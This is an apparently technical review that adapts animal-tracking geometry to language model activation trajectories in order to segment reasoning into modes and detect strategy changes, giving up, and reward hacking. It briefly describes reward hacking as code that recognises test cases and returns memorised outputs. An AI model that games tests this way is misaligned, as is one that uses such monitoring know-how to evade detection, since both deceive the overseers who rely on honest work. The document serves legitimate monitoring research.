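# Segmenting language model reasoning into behavioral modes with trajectory geometry

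## How behaviour is read from animal tracks, and what a language model's track is

As a language model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers for each word or fragment of a word. Each list is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the points in order form a path. Trajectory geometry, applied to language models, means measuring how long this path's steps are, how sharply it turns, and how directly it gets from one end to the other. Researchers hope to use such measurements to divide a long stretch of reasoning into modes, which are behaviours that last for a while, such as trying out an approach or checking an answer. A method that did this reliably could flag when a model changes its strategy, gives up, or starts to game the test it is meant to pass.

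The idea comes from movement ecology, the study of how and why organisms move. The field is large, and *A decade of movement ecology* (Joo, Picardi and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 8,000 papers from 2009 to 2018. Ecologists have long inferred what an animal is doing from the shape of its track, and they have also learned a lot about how that inference fails.

### From position fixes to behaviour

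A tag on an animal records its position at intervals. Each recorded position is a fix, and the fixes in order of time make up a track. Edelhoff, Signer and Balkenhol (2016) point out in *Path segmentation for beginners* that the track only approximates the animal's continuous path. How good the approximation is depends on how often the tag takes a fix.

Ecologists describe animal tracks mainly by step length and turning angle. *Scale dependence in hidden Markov models for animal movement* (Michelot and Storey, 2025) defines step length as the straight-line distance between two successive fixes, and turning angle as the change of direction between one step and the next. The turning angle is zero when the animal keeps straight on and 180 degrees when it doubles back. On a flat map, the first position and heading, together with the step lengths and turning angles, determine the rest of the track,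 as *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (Patterson, Parton and colleagues, 2016) notes. Ecologists also use summaries of longer stretches, such as directness, which they usually call the straightness index. It is the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path taken, so it is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a round trip.

Ecologists infer behaviour from these numbers using the fact that prey tends to come in patches. An animal crossing the empty ground between patches does best to move fast and straight, while one that has found a patch does best to slow down and turn often, which keeps it near the food. So they read long straight stretches as travel and short winding ones as searching or feeding. A resting animal stays put, but small errors in the recorded positions make its track show tiny steps in random directions.

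In *Foraging behaviour of a continental shelf marine predator, the grey seal*, Nowak, Bowen and colleagues (2020) tagged 117 adult seals on Sable Island, off Nova Scotia, and got usable tracks from 79 of them. The tags took a GPS fix about every 15 minutes while a seal was at the surface. From these fixes, the researchers interpolated one position every three hours. They then fitted a two-state hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state switches at random over time and determines what the observer is likely to record. In one state, each move closely resembled the previous one in speed and direction (a correlation of about 0.9) and the seal hardly turned. In the other, the correlation was about 0.2 and the seal moved more slowly. The researchers named these states "travelling" and "apparent foraging".

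The word "apparent" is needed because the tags did not record seals catching fish. The track shows only slow, winding movement, and the ecologists inferred foraging from what they know about seals. The inference was reasonable, since on a map the states divided the trips neatly into an outward leg, a period on the feeding grounds and a return leg. But the ecologists acknowledge that the label is partly wrong. Video and accelerometer recordings from the same population indicate that seals also rest at the surface and sleep at depth. A two-state model has no separate state for sleep, so it probably counts some sleep as foraging. The share of positions classified as foraging ranged from 47 to 83 percent, depending on the year and the sex of the animals, and Nowak and colleagues think these figures are likely too high.

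This hazard is not specific to seals. A fitted state is a category that a statistical model assigns to part of a track, and the fitting procedure picks up the strongest patterns in the data. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an animal that rests, feeds and travels. A model with three states might group rest and feeding together, because the steps look alike, and use the remaining state to split travel into short and long trips. The data may also be too coarse to show the distinction one wants. For lions in the Kalahari with one recorded position an hour, *Fast and scalable inference in hidden Markov models with Gaussian fields* (2026) uses two states, mostly inactive and more active. Adding a third state split the active one into two parts that overlapped heavily and did not last.

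Even clean states need careful interpretation. In the framework that Joo and colleagues describe, an animal's internal state, its ability to move, its ability to navigate and its surroundings together produce its path. A seal may turn because it is hungry, or because the bank ends there. To infer the internal state from the path, researchers have to measure the other three factors or hold them roughly constant.

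### What a language model's track is

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding its output to the numbers. The values in a token's list after a given layer form an activation vector. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) recorded eleven models with 28 to 64 layers and activation vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 entries.

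After the last layer, the model converts the activation vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities (minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm) measures how uncertain the next token is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and large if many tokens share it. The system then draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Models trained to reason this way can write thousands of tokens on a single problem.

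A track is what one gets by choosing a layer and lining up its activation vectors in the order of the tokens. Gjølbye and colleagues did this for 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, keeping every tenth token at five layers. They computed directness exactly as an ecologist would, and they cite the movement ecologists for its pitfalls. The proposed correspondence is simple enough:

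| Animal tracking | Language model |
|---|---|
| Fix: one recorded position | Activation vector at one token and one layer |
| Track: the fixes in order of time | The activation vectors along a reasoning trace |
| Sampling interval, in minutes or hours | Number of tokens between recorded vectors |
| Mode: travelling, foraging, resting | Kind of reasoning: exploring, calculating, checking |

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, tested whether language models do anything like foraging. They used a task from psychology, asking five fairly small models to name as many animals as they could. People given this task name animals in clusters, such as several farm animals and then several sea animals. Psychologists describe this as foraging in memory, where a person exploits one patch and then leaves for another. The models'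 lists had the same structure. The models gave a lower probability to the next word when it opened a new cluster. They also became more likely to switch as they ran out of animals in the current category that were strongly active but not yet named, much as an animal leaves a patch it has stripped.

Leckie and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activation vectors as input, to tell switches from continuations. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here a switch) above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On categories left out of training, the best scores for the largest Gemma model were 0.72 one token before the switch and 0.87 at the switch itself. Pushing the activation vectors along a direction derived from the "before" probe raised the share of switches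 in that model's lists from 0.29 to 0.70, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 0.07.

The study shows that a language model has distinct modes, at least in an easy listing task, and that they leave traces researchers can read and even manipulate. But the probe uses only a vector's position, not step length or turning angle. The study is therefore good evidence for the ecologists' account of search, but it somewhat weakens the case for using their measures, because a competing method already works well.

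### Shape and location

Moving and rotating a whole track on a map changes its location but not its step lengths, turning angles, directness or curvature (how sharply it bends locally). Quantities that stay the same under these changes are descriptors of shape. Location can also be informative about animals. Middle Bank, off Nova Scotia, is a known feeding ground for grey seals, so a single recorded position there suggests foraging even without a turning angle.

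*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to expect that a track's shape carries information its position doesn't. The researchers had a model rewrite 30 logical arguments, each 8 to 16 steps long, across 20 topics and four languages, so that the same chain of inference appeared in texts about weather or sport, in English or Japanese. They fed the texts to several models, averaged the activation vectors within each sentence, and compared the resulting tracks. In one small model, Qwen3 0.6B, the positions of two tracks had a similarity of 0.85 when the texts shared a language and 0.26 when they shared the same logic. Curvature instead correlated at 0.53 between texts with the same logic and 0.13 between texts in the same language. Shuffling the steps of the arguments eliminated the agreement in curvature but barely changed the agreement in position.

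That result is striking, but it doesn't show that curvature can detect a change of mode. The models processed finished arguments rather than generating their own reasoning, so there was no change of mode to detect. Texts built on one template may also share features besides their logic, such as long sentences and connecting words in the same places, and curvature could reflect those features.

Some work called trajectory analysis does not concern shape in this sense. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi and colleagues (2026) argue that probes on single activation vectors learn surface patterns of words, and they get better results from the changes between one layer and the next. Their path runs through the model's layers at a single token, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues follow one layer through time. Their classifier also receives each change as a full vector, including its direction, so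 it would no longer recognise a path that had been rotated. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, Damirchi's group found that these full vectors predict valid reasoning better than simple descriptors of the motion do, which suggests that step lengths and angles alone may not be enough.

Results from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, are more encouraging. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, ran stories through the model, fitted a straight line to the activation vectors of the last three words, and measured how far the next vector fell from the continuation of that line. This deviation was almost uncorrelated with the word's improbability under the model (0.044) and only weakly correlated with step length (0.16). It also helped predict how long people took to read the word, although its effect was small compared with that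 of improbability. So departure from the recent direction is at least a separate quantity, which one could not recover from the word's output probability.

### Where the correspondence is weak

An animal's path becomes nearly straight when sampled finely enough because, in a phrase that Michelot and Storey quote, "all life has a front and rear end". Its body also limits how far it can move between samples, so a seal cannot travel forty kilometres in a second. Activation vectors have no such physical limit. The residual stream at each token begins with a vector that represents that token, so "the" and "therefore" start from different places whatever the model is doing, and part of the movement from step to step comes only from the change of word. Barenholtz found that directional structure in GPT-2 was strictly local, extending over only a few words. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise, as part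 of their theory, that a smooth curve underlies the separate points, but an ordinary recording cannot be sampled more finely to look for it, because a model's track has no recorded positions between one token and the next.

A language model's track also has far more dimensions than an animal's. In a plane, two unrelated directions can make any angle, and the absolute value of the cosine between them averages 0.64. Barenholtz reports an average of 0.029 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the same formula, the square root of 2/(πd) for d dimensions, gives about 0.013 for 3,584. Unrelated steps therefore meet at almost exactly a right angle, so random turning looks very different from what an ecologist would expect. The turning angle also narrows down the next direction far less. On a map, a turn of 40 degrees leaves two possibilities, left and right. In 3,584 dimensions, it leaves a sphere of possible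 directions that itself has 3,582 dimensions. Keeping only step lengths and turning angles therefore preserves an ecologist's whole track but discards nearly all of a language model's, and the discarded part may not be noise.

The deepest difference may be that a language model's track has no fixed unit of length, whereas a kilometre is the same for every seal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Distances stay the same when the space is shifted or rotated, but not when it is rescaled. Angles also stay the same under uniform rescaling, as does directness, because it is a ratio of two distances. Uneven stretching preserves none of these measurements. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model behaves identically if any invertible linear map,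 which could be an uneven stretch, is applied to the final layer's activation vectors and undone in the step that produces the probabilities.

A step of (1, 1) followed by a step of (1, −1) makes a right-angle turn and has a directness of 0.71. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten shrinks the turn to about 11 degrees and raises the directness above 0.99, even though the model and its outputs are unchanged. Within a single trained model the coordinates stay fixed, so comparing one stretch of a track with another is still fair. Applying a threshold from one model to another is much harder to defend.

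A language model is easier to study than a seal in some ways. Its recordings can be free of gaps and GPS error, and researchers can run the same problem a hundred times or, as Leckie and colleagues showed, intervene on its internal states. The model also leaves a transcript, which helps researchers check their results. But the transcript means that trajectory analysis has to show something the text doesn't, a requirement ecologists don't face because seals leave no written account of their behaviour.

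### What a detector has to find

Three shifts of mode matter most here, and they fit the ecological picture unequally well.

A model changes strategy when it drops one approach to a problem for another, such as switching from algebra to trying small cases. This is similar to a forager leaving a patch. The kind of movement can be the same before and after the switch. A seal that leaves one bank to hunt on another forages at both, and only its movement during the crossing is different.

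A model gives up when it stops trying to solve the problem and settles for something less, such as a guess. We would expect its behaviour to differ before and after that point. Giving up is hard to distinguish from finishing, because a model that writes "this cannot be done" has given up only if the task was possible.

Reward hacking means pursuing a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. A standard example is code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without computing them. The definition depends on what the designers wanted, not on how the model works, and writing out a table of memorised answers may look, step for step, like writing a program that computes them. Ecologists can identify behavioural modes from tracks because animals move differently in each mode. It is an open question whether a language model's track also differs when it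 is reward hacking.

For each of these shifts there are two claims to test, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The weaker claim is that the shape of the track changes when the mode changes. The stronger claim is that shape carries information beyond what location, the text and the length of the trace already give. Suppose a track bends sharply whenever a model changes strategy, because the model writes "Alternatively" at those moments. The weaker claim would be true, but searching the text for "Alternatively" would detect the same changes. Length can also mislead, because longer tracks are less direct for purely mechanical reasons.

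Gjølbye and colleagues come closest to linking shape with one of these shifts. They had three language models label the sentences of programming traces for behaviours such as changing strategy or voicing doubt. In most of the reasoning models, the rates of these two behaviours correlated with the relation between a problem's difficulty and the shape of the track. But the rates are for whole problems, so they cannot show that a track bends at the moment the strategy changes. The labels and the tracks also come from the same generated text, and the researchers call the result descriptive.

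## Choosing what to record: layers, tokens, sentences or output probabilities

A model with 28 layers computes 280,000 activation vectors, one for each token at each layer, while writing a 10,000-token reasoning trace. These vectors form a grid with tokens as columns and layers as rows. A column shows how the activation for one token changes from layer to layer, and a row shows how the activations at one layer change as the text grows. A researcher builds a trajectory by choosing a sequence of vectors from this grid, and that choice limits what later analysis can find.

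### One token through the layers

A path through the layers at one token position has one point per layer, however long the trace is, which avoids distortions from length. It may show how the model arrives at its next word, but it cannot show that the model was exploring two hundred tokens ago and is checking now. Detecting that shift would require computing a descriptor at every position and following it from token to token, which is again a trajectory along the text.

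*Truth as a Trajectory* tested whether the movement of a model's internal state from layer to layer could identify correct answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and questions that each came with a candidate answer. The first tests used scalar descriptors, single numbers such as the step length between layers, the curvature and the total length of the path. Most did better than guessing, and step length did best, but none consistently matched the model's own accuracy in picking answers.

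They then kept the full displacement vector from each layer to the next, with its thousands of entries, and trained a small neural network on the sequence of these vectors. A network trained on Llama's vectors for one set of school science questions averaged 79.3 percent on eight other benchmarks, against 70.5 percent for a probe on the middle layer. The comparison with the scalar descriptors was uneven, though, because the network had 4.8 million trained parameters and the descriptors had none.

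The best-performing version joins the columns of all the tokens end to end, rather than using a single column. The average fell to 73.7 percent with only the last token's column and to 70.4 percent with only the middle layer's row. Raw activation vectors did better than displacements after training on those science questions (83.6 percent) but worse after training on another set (69.9 against 76.8 percent). Every answer was written in advance, so no model changed its way of reasoning during the experiment.

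### Along the text

A row is the closest equivalent to an animal's track. Each point has a time, so a researcher can locate a change in time to within one token. However, part of every step reflects only the change from one word to the next.

Recording once per sentence reduces this problem. One can average the vectors across each sentence, as Zhou and colleagues did, or take the vector at each full stop, so that every point starts from the same token. Both methods lose changes within a sentence, and their steps cover unequal lengths of text.

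In a conversation, the track can be coarser still, with one point per turn. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the activation vector at the last token of each user message, at one intermediate layer of Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were maths and coding problems whose details arrived piece by piece, and airline and shop customer service from the τ-Bench benchmark. In all six combinations of task and model they compared, the tracks of failed conversations turned more sharply on average than those of successful ones. The average cosine of the turning angle was 0.03 to 0.15 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1. The points also spread out faster in successful conversations, although this difference was not statistically significant for the airline tasks.

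Failed conversations also run longer, and Liang and colleagues warn that length alone could produce such differences. They therefore record exactly one vector per turn, which makes steps comparable across conversations. But a failed conversation still has more turns, so length could still affect averages over whole conversations. It is safer to compare the two groups at the same turn, as Liang and colleagues also did for the maths tasks.

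Liang and colleagues then used these descriptors to trigger a Qwen3 model's longer "thinking" mode before it acted, whenever the track turned back sharply enough or spread out fast enough. They report that success on τ-Bench rose from 24.1 to 39.6 percent. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the geometry, since thinking on the first two turns alone gives an average of 34.9 percent. Every triggered version also made the model think on those turns, because a turning angle requires three points. The 39.6 percent figure also comes from taking the higher-scoring of the two triggers in each of four settings.

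### Layers and tokens together

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) combined changes across layers with changes across tokens. At every layer, they measured how far the activation vector moved from one token to the next. They gave more weight to layers that changed the token's vector a lot, then averaged the result over the trace to get one score per trace, which they call StALT. They tested how well StALT tells correct answers from wrong ones on five reasoning models and two other models. The table compares its AUROC on two of the reasoning models with that of two simpler scores, the number of tokens (fewer counts as better) and the entropy of the next-token probabilities (lower counts as better).

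| Questions | Qwen3 4B: StALT | Tokens | Entropy | gpt-oss-20b: StALT | Tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Hard science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Exam questions, science (MMLU-Pro) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
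| Exam questions, other subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

StALT predicts correctness about as well as token count for Qwen3 4B, and worse than token count on every set for gpt-oss-20b. It does capture something besides length, since it still predicted correctness among Qwen3 4B traces of similar length on MATH-500. But one number per trace doesn't show where in the trace anything happened. The first quarter of those traces alone gave 0.63, against 0.69 for the whole traces, so StALT seems more likely to reflect a lasting property of the attempt or the problem than an event in the middle.

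### Output and answer probabilities

One can also skip the grid and record the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each token. Entropy has a fixed unit, unlike distances between activation vectors, so applying one threshold to several models is easier to justify. Computing it also requires only the output probabilities, without access to the model's internals.

A single number has no direction, however, so there is no turning angle to measure. Token entropy also measures uncertainty about the next word rather than the plan, so it can be low even in the middle of a hopeless approach. Interrupting the model at intervals and recording the probability it gives to each possible answer comes closer to measuring progress. These probabilities could show when the model settles on an answer, but not which method it used.

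### How often to record

Ecologists have found that the sampling interval changes the behaviour they infer from the same path. Postlethwaite and Dennis (2013), in *Effects of Temporal Resolution on an Inferential Model of Animal Movement*, recorded the positions of four brushtail possums in New Zealand every five minutes at night, then discarded some positions to simulate intervals of up to an hour. At five minutes, a two-state model separated slow movement full of reversals from fast, nearly straight movement. At 30 and 60 minutes, both states had turning angles spread almost evenly over all directions, so turning angle no longer distinguished them.

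In *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models*, Larue, Farr and colleagues (2026) thinned caribou tracks in the same way, to intervals of 20, 60 and 120 minutes. At fixes shared between versions, the fitted states differed on average 20.9 percent of the time for two-state models and 46.0 percent for three-state models. In one herd, increasing the interval from 20 to 120 minutes raised the average stationary spell from 168 to 760 minutes for the same caribou on the same days.

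Modes seem to last longer when the stride between recordings is longer, because the recordings miss more of the occasions when the model switched and switched back. A formula that Michelot and Storey give shows the size of this effect. Suppose a language model has two modes and leaves either one with probability 0.05 at each token, so a mode lasts 20 tokens on average. The probability of finding the model in the other mode n tokens later is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). With a stride of ten tokens, this is 0.33, so a mode appears to last about 31 tokens. With a stride of 30 tokens, roughly a long sentence, it is 0.48. A mode then appears to last about 63 tokens, and knowing the current mode barely helps predict the mode at the next recording.

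Sparse sampling can create a spurious pattern. Michelot and Storey simulated animals that keep returning to a centre. When positions were recorded often, the typical turn was close to zero, but beyond a certain interval it jumped to 180 degrees because most steps now led back across the centre. Wide spacing between points in the text may also be the only reason most of Liang and colleagues' groups had a negative median cosine in their turn-by-turn tracks. They interpret the negative values as the model reversing its previous update, but in a space of many dimensions, points scattered independently around a fixed centre already give an average cosine of about −0.5, because each point ends one step and begins the next.

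Very frequent recording can violate the standard hidden Markov model's assumption that successive observations are independent once the state is known. A bird recorded every second, for example, carries momentum from one step into the next. In simulations from *Autoregressive hidden Markov models for high-resolution animal movement data* (Stoye, Hoyer and Langrock, 2024), allowing for this dependence raised the share of correctly classified points from about 91 to about 95 percent.

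A more radical solution is to give up fixed intervals. In *Behavioural state identification from ultra‐high‐frequency movement data*, Alharbi, Blackwell and colleagues start from recordings made at least once a second, find where the animal actually turned, and define a step as the straight run between two turns. In *Efficient Statistical Inference for High Frequency Movement Data*, Alharbi (2025) finds these turns by looking for change points in the animal's heading. On simulated tracks and goat tracks, the ordinary method was sometimes quite inaccurate and very sensitive to the sampling frequency in situations where the new method identified more than 95 percent of states correctly.

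For a language model, the obvious strides hide different things:

- A stride of one token leaves nothing out, but the jumps from word to word can drown a slow drift in the reasoning.
- A stride of ten tokens can skip a remark like "Wait, that's wrong" entirely. It also keeps the noise from individual words, because it samples whatever word happens to come tenth. Averaging ten vectors would reduce that noise, but skipping nine of them does not.
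- A stride of one sentence hides a reversal in mid-sentence. It also mixes steps of different durations, which the standard hidden Markov model cannot handle. Alharbi and colleagues had to build a new model that takes durations into account.

Postlethwaite and Dennis advise matching the sampling interval to the time scale of the behaviour, and sampling more often than necessary where possible. Nobody knows in advance how long a language model's modes last, so the second recommendation is more useful here. It also takes little storage, since 10,000 vectors of 3,584 entries from one layer take up about 72 megabytes at 16 bits per entry. A researcher can record every token, thin the track afterwards, and be suspicious of any mode that appears at only one sampling interval.

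### Which coordinates to measure in

Distances also depend on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 entries, and from one token to the next 999 of them change by 1 and the last changes by 100. The squared distance is 999 + 10,000, and the single large coordinate contributes 91 percent of it. If the other 999 coordinates start moving twice as far, the step length rises only from 105 to 118. The effect on turning angles is worse. If the 999 coordinates keep moving steadily in one direction while the large one goes up by 100 and then back down, the cosine between the two steps is −0.82, so the track appears to turn by 145 degrees even though it is straight in all but one coordinate.

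Real models have such coordinates. *Truth as a Trajectory* reports that large and fairly persistent components often dominate raw activation vectors. Subtracting successive positions removes a large component if it stays constant, but not if it fluctuates. Furuya and Tanimura's results show a similar imbalance between layers. Their formula has a setting for how evenly the layers are weighted, and when it is almost zero, the layer with the largest change gets all the weight. For Qwen3 1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.7771 at every setting they tried from almost zero to ten, so in practice a single layer determined the score at each token.

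Dividing each activation vector by its length removes differences in overall size, but a dominant coordinate still dominates the direction. Furuya and Tanimura tested something close to this by replacing distances with the cosine similarity between successive vectors. For Qwen3 8B on school maths, the AUROC was 0.16, which is as informative as 0.84 with the sign reversed. The reversal is expected because similarity is low where distance is high. The corresponding distance scored 0.82, so discarding the vectors' lengths did not weaken the signal in this case. Furuya and Tanimura probably misread the result when they conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement and not in its direction alone.

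Another option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over a large reference set, which has to be the same for every track. All 1,000 coordinates in the example would then count equally, including any that hold only noise.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeps the first few. On raw vectors it makes the problem worse, because the first component in the example would be almost entirely the large coordinate. Standardising the coordinates first avoids this, but the directions with the most variance may still reflect the topic of the text and not the mode of reasoning. Whitening keeps all the components and rescales them to equal variance, so uneven stretching of the space does not affect distances. But it requires many more vectors than dimensions, and it magnifies directions in which the vectors barely vary. Contrastive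 embedding methods such as CEBRA learn a new space from the data. Each of these choices can change the result, so a result that holds under several of them deserves more trust than one that depends on a single choice.

### Which track for which shift

To reveal a shift of mode, a track must consist of measurements taken along the text at intervals shorter than the event being studied. A single token's path through the layers does not meet this requirement, and neither does a score for a whole trace. The table lists tracks that could work in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether the signs in the last column occur.

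| Shift of mode | Track | Interval | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of strategy | One layer along the text | One to ten tokens, or one sentence | A brief run of long steps or sharp turns, with similar movement on either side |
| Giving up on a problem | Answer probabilities, or one layer at sentence ends | One sentence | Answer probabilities that stop moving, or a lasting change in how the track moves |
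| Giving up during a long conversation | One layer, one point per turn | One turn | Points that stop spreading out |
| Reward hacking within one piece of code | One layer along the text, with a layer-path descriptor at each token | One token, averaged over each line of code | A stretch that moves differently from ordinary coding |
| Reward hacking over many actions | One layer, one point per action | One action | A lasting change of direction after the model finds the loophole |

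## Computing step length, turning angle, directness and curvature

A recorded track is a list of positions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, each with d coordinates. Subtracting each position from the next gives the steps, uₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. The usual descriptors depend on the lengths of these steps and the angles between them, so the same formulas work for a seal's track on a map, where d is 2, and for a language model's, where d is in the thousands.

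| Descriptor | Formula | Points needed | Effect of doubling every coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | ‖uₜ‖ | Two | Doubles |
| Cosine of the turning angle θ | uₜ·uₜ₊₁ / (‖uₜ‖ ‖uₜ₊₁‖) | Three | None |
| Menger curvature | 2 sin θ / ‖uₜ + uₜ₊₁‖ | Three | Halves |
| Directness | ‖xₙ − x₀‖ / (‖u₁‖ + … + ‖uₙ‖) | A whole stretch | None |
| Curvature variability | Standard deviation of the Menger curvatures | A whole stretch | Halves |
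| Mean squared displacement over k steps | Average of ‖xₜ₊ₖ − xₜ‖² | A whole stretch, or many tracks | Quadruples |
| Sinuosity | √(2d / (m × ((1 + c)/(1 − c) + b²))) | A whole stretch | Falls by a factor of 1.41 |

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and u·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). In the last row, m is the mean step length, c is the mean cosine of the turning angles, and b is the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by their mean.

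### Local descriptors

Step length, turning angle and Menger curvature are local measures with a value at almost every point, so a researcher can follow them along the track and look for where they change.

When positions are equally spaced in time, step length measures speed. Garriga, Palmer and colleagues (2015), in *Expectation-Maximization Binary Clustering for Behavioural Annotation*, combine speed with turning to refine the basic contrast between travel and search. They interpret slow movement as rest if it is straight and intensive search if it winds, and fast movement as travel if it is straight and extensive search if it winds. These interpretations, they add, depend on the species and the variables chosen. Nobody has established equivalent interpretations for a language model.

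Menger curvature combines angle and distance. Any three points that are not in a straight line lie on exactly one circle, and the curvature is one divided by that circle's radius. Zhou and colleagues prefer it to the cosine because two bends with the same angle but different step lengths get different values. (Their derivation at one point writes the distance in the denominator as ‖v − u‖, for successive steps u and v. This is a slip, since the distance from the first point to the third is ‖u + v‖.)

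That sensitivity to distance becomes a problem in thousands of dimensions. Unrelated steps are almost exactly perpendicular there, so sin θ is close to 1 and the curvature is close to 2/√(‖uₜ‖² + ‖uₜ₊₁‖²). For such steps, Menger curvature mostly reflects inverse step length rather than angle, so anyone who reports a curvature effect should check whether step length alone gives the same result.

### Descriptors of a longer stretch

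Directness has several names, including the net-to-gross displacement ratio in *Multifractal random walk in copepod behavior*. Gjølbye and colleagues use directness alongside curvature variability, which measures how unevenly a track bends and is zero for both a straight line and a perfect circle.

Mean squared displacement shows how quickly a track spreads out. Ecologists compare it with what a correlated random walk would do, meaning a walk in which each step tends to continue in roughly the direction of the last one but is otherwise random. Benhamou (2018), in *Mean squared displacement and sinuosity of three-dimensional random search movements*, shows that the expected squared displacement after n steps is

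n·E(l²) + E(l)² × (2c/(1 − c)) × (n − (1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c)),

where E(l) is the mean step length and E(l²) the mean squared step length. The formula is the same in the plane and in space. While n is small and c is close to 1, squared displacement grows roughly as n², as it does on a straight line. When n is large it grows in proportion to n, however persistent the walker is. Only a lasting preference for one direction, which Codling (2008) calls a bias, keeps the distance itself growing in proportion to the number of steps.

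Sinuosity is a measure of winding based on this result. Its square is 2d times the path length divided by the expected squared displacement of a long walk. Benhamou gives the factor as 4 in the plane and 6 in space, and 2d generalizes it to d dimensions. The formula holds only if left and right turns balance and if step lengths and turns are independent of each other and of their own past values.

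A language model's track could easily break these conditions. If its points scatter independently around a fixed centre, the average cosine is −0.5 and squared displacement does not grow with the number of steps. For steps of nearly equal length, however, the formula predicts that it grows by a third of the squared step length with every step.

### A worked example

An example path visits nine points in the plane: (0, 0), (3, 0), (6, 1), (9, 1), (12, 2), (12, 3), (14, 3), (14, 4) and (13, 4). Its first four steps run almost straight, and its last four follow a winding route.

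At the first bend, the steps are (3, 0) and (3, 1). Their dot product is 9 and their lengths are 3 and 3.16, so the cosine is 0.95 and the turn is 18 degrees. The sine of the turn is 0.316 and the distance from the first point to the third is 6.08, so the Menger curvature is 2 × 0.316 / 6.08, or 0.10. At the first bend inside the winding half, the steps are (0, 1) and (2, 0). The cosine is 0, so the turn is 90 degrees. The distance is 2.24 and the curvature is 0.89.

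| Descriptor | Straight half | Winding half |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step length | 3.08 | 1.25 |
| Turning angles | 18°, 18°, 18° | 90°, 90°, 90° |
| Mean cosine | 0.95 | 0 |
| Menger curvatures | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.89, 0.89, 1.41 |
| Curvature variability | 0 | 0.25 |
| Directness | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Sinuosity | 0.18 | 1.69 |
| Mean squared displacement, one step | 9.5 | 1.75 |
| Mean squared displacement, two steps | 37 | 4 |

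Doubling the number of steps multiplies the squared displacement by 3.9 in the straight half, close to the factor of 4 for a straight line, and by 2.3 in the winding half, close to the factor of 2 for a random walk. Curvature depends on step length as well as turning angle. All three turns in the winding half are right angles, and the last curvature is higher only because the steps around it are shorter.

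### Why directness suits travel better than search

The directness of the winding half depends heavily on chance. If the last step had gone right instead of left, to (15, 4), directness would have been 0.72 instead of 0.45, even though the step lengths, the sizes of the turning angles and the sinuosity would all have stayed the same.

Benhamou (2004), in *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path*, matches the measure to the kind of path. Directness suits an animal heading for a goal because it measures how efficiently the animal gets there. A searching animal has no known goal, and the distance between the start and end of its path depends largely on when the recording stopped. For search paths, Benhamou recommends sinuosity, which uses the turns and step lengths along the path. *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion*, a later study of an invasive arthropod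 on the Kerguelen islands, also calls directness inapplicable to random trajectories.

Chance matters less as dimensions are added. If each step is an independent draw that spreads equally in all directions, the squared displacement varies by about √(2/d) of its mean, which is 100 percent in the plane but only 2.4 percent in 3,584 dimensions. If a language model's trajectory wandered at random through all its dimensions, its directness would be very repeatable but would mainly reflect the number of steps. A more basic difficulty is that choosing between directness and sinuosity requires knowing whether the model is carrying out a plan or looking for one, which the descriptor was supposed to reveal.

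### The cost of a window

The directness of the whole nine-point track is 0.79, which does not show that its halves differ. To mark a shift, a descriptor that covers several steps, such as directness, must be computed over a short window that slides along the track one step at a time.

With a window of four steps, directness along the example track is 0.99, 0.92, 0.90, 0.81, 0.45. The real change falls in the middle of the third window, but most of the drop comes in the last one, because the long straight steps dominate every window that contains them. With a window of two steps, the values are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.87, 0.75, 0.75, 0.71. The drop now starts in the right place but is much shallower. In many dimensions, the directness of two unrelated steps of equal length cannot be far below 0.71, whereas for twenty such steps it would be about 0.22.

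A long window also hides short events. Suppose a four-step square loop that ends where it began interrupts a straight track of equal steps. A four-step window over the loop has a directness of 0, but a twenty-step window containing the loop has a directness of 0.80, and a hundred-step window has 0.96. For a model recorded every ten tokens, twenty steps are 200 tokens, which may be longer than the whole detour.

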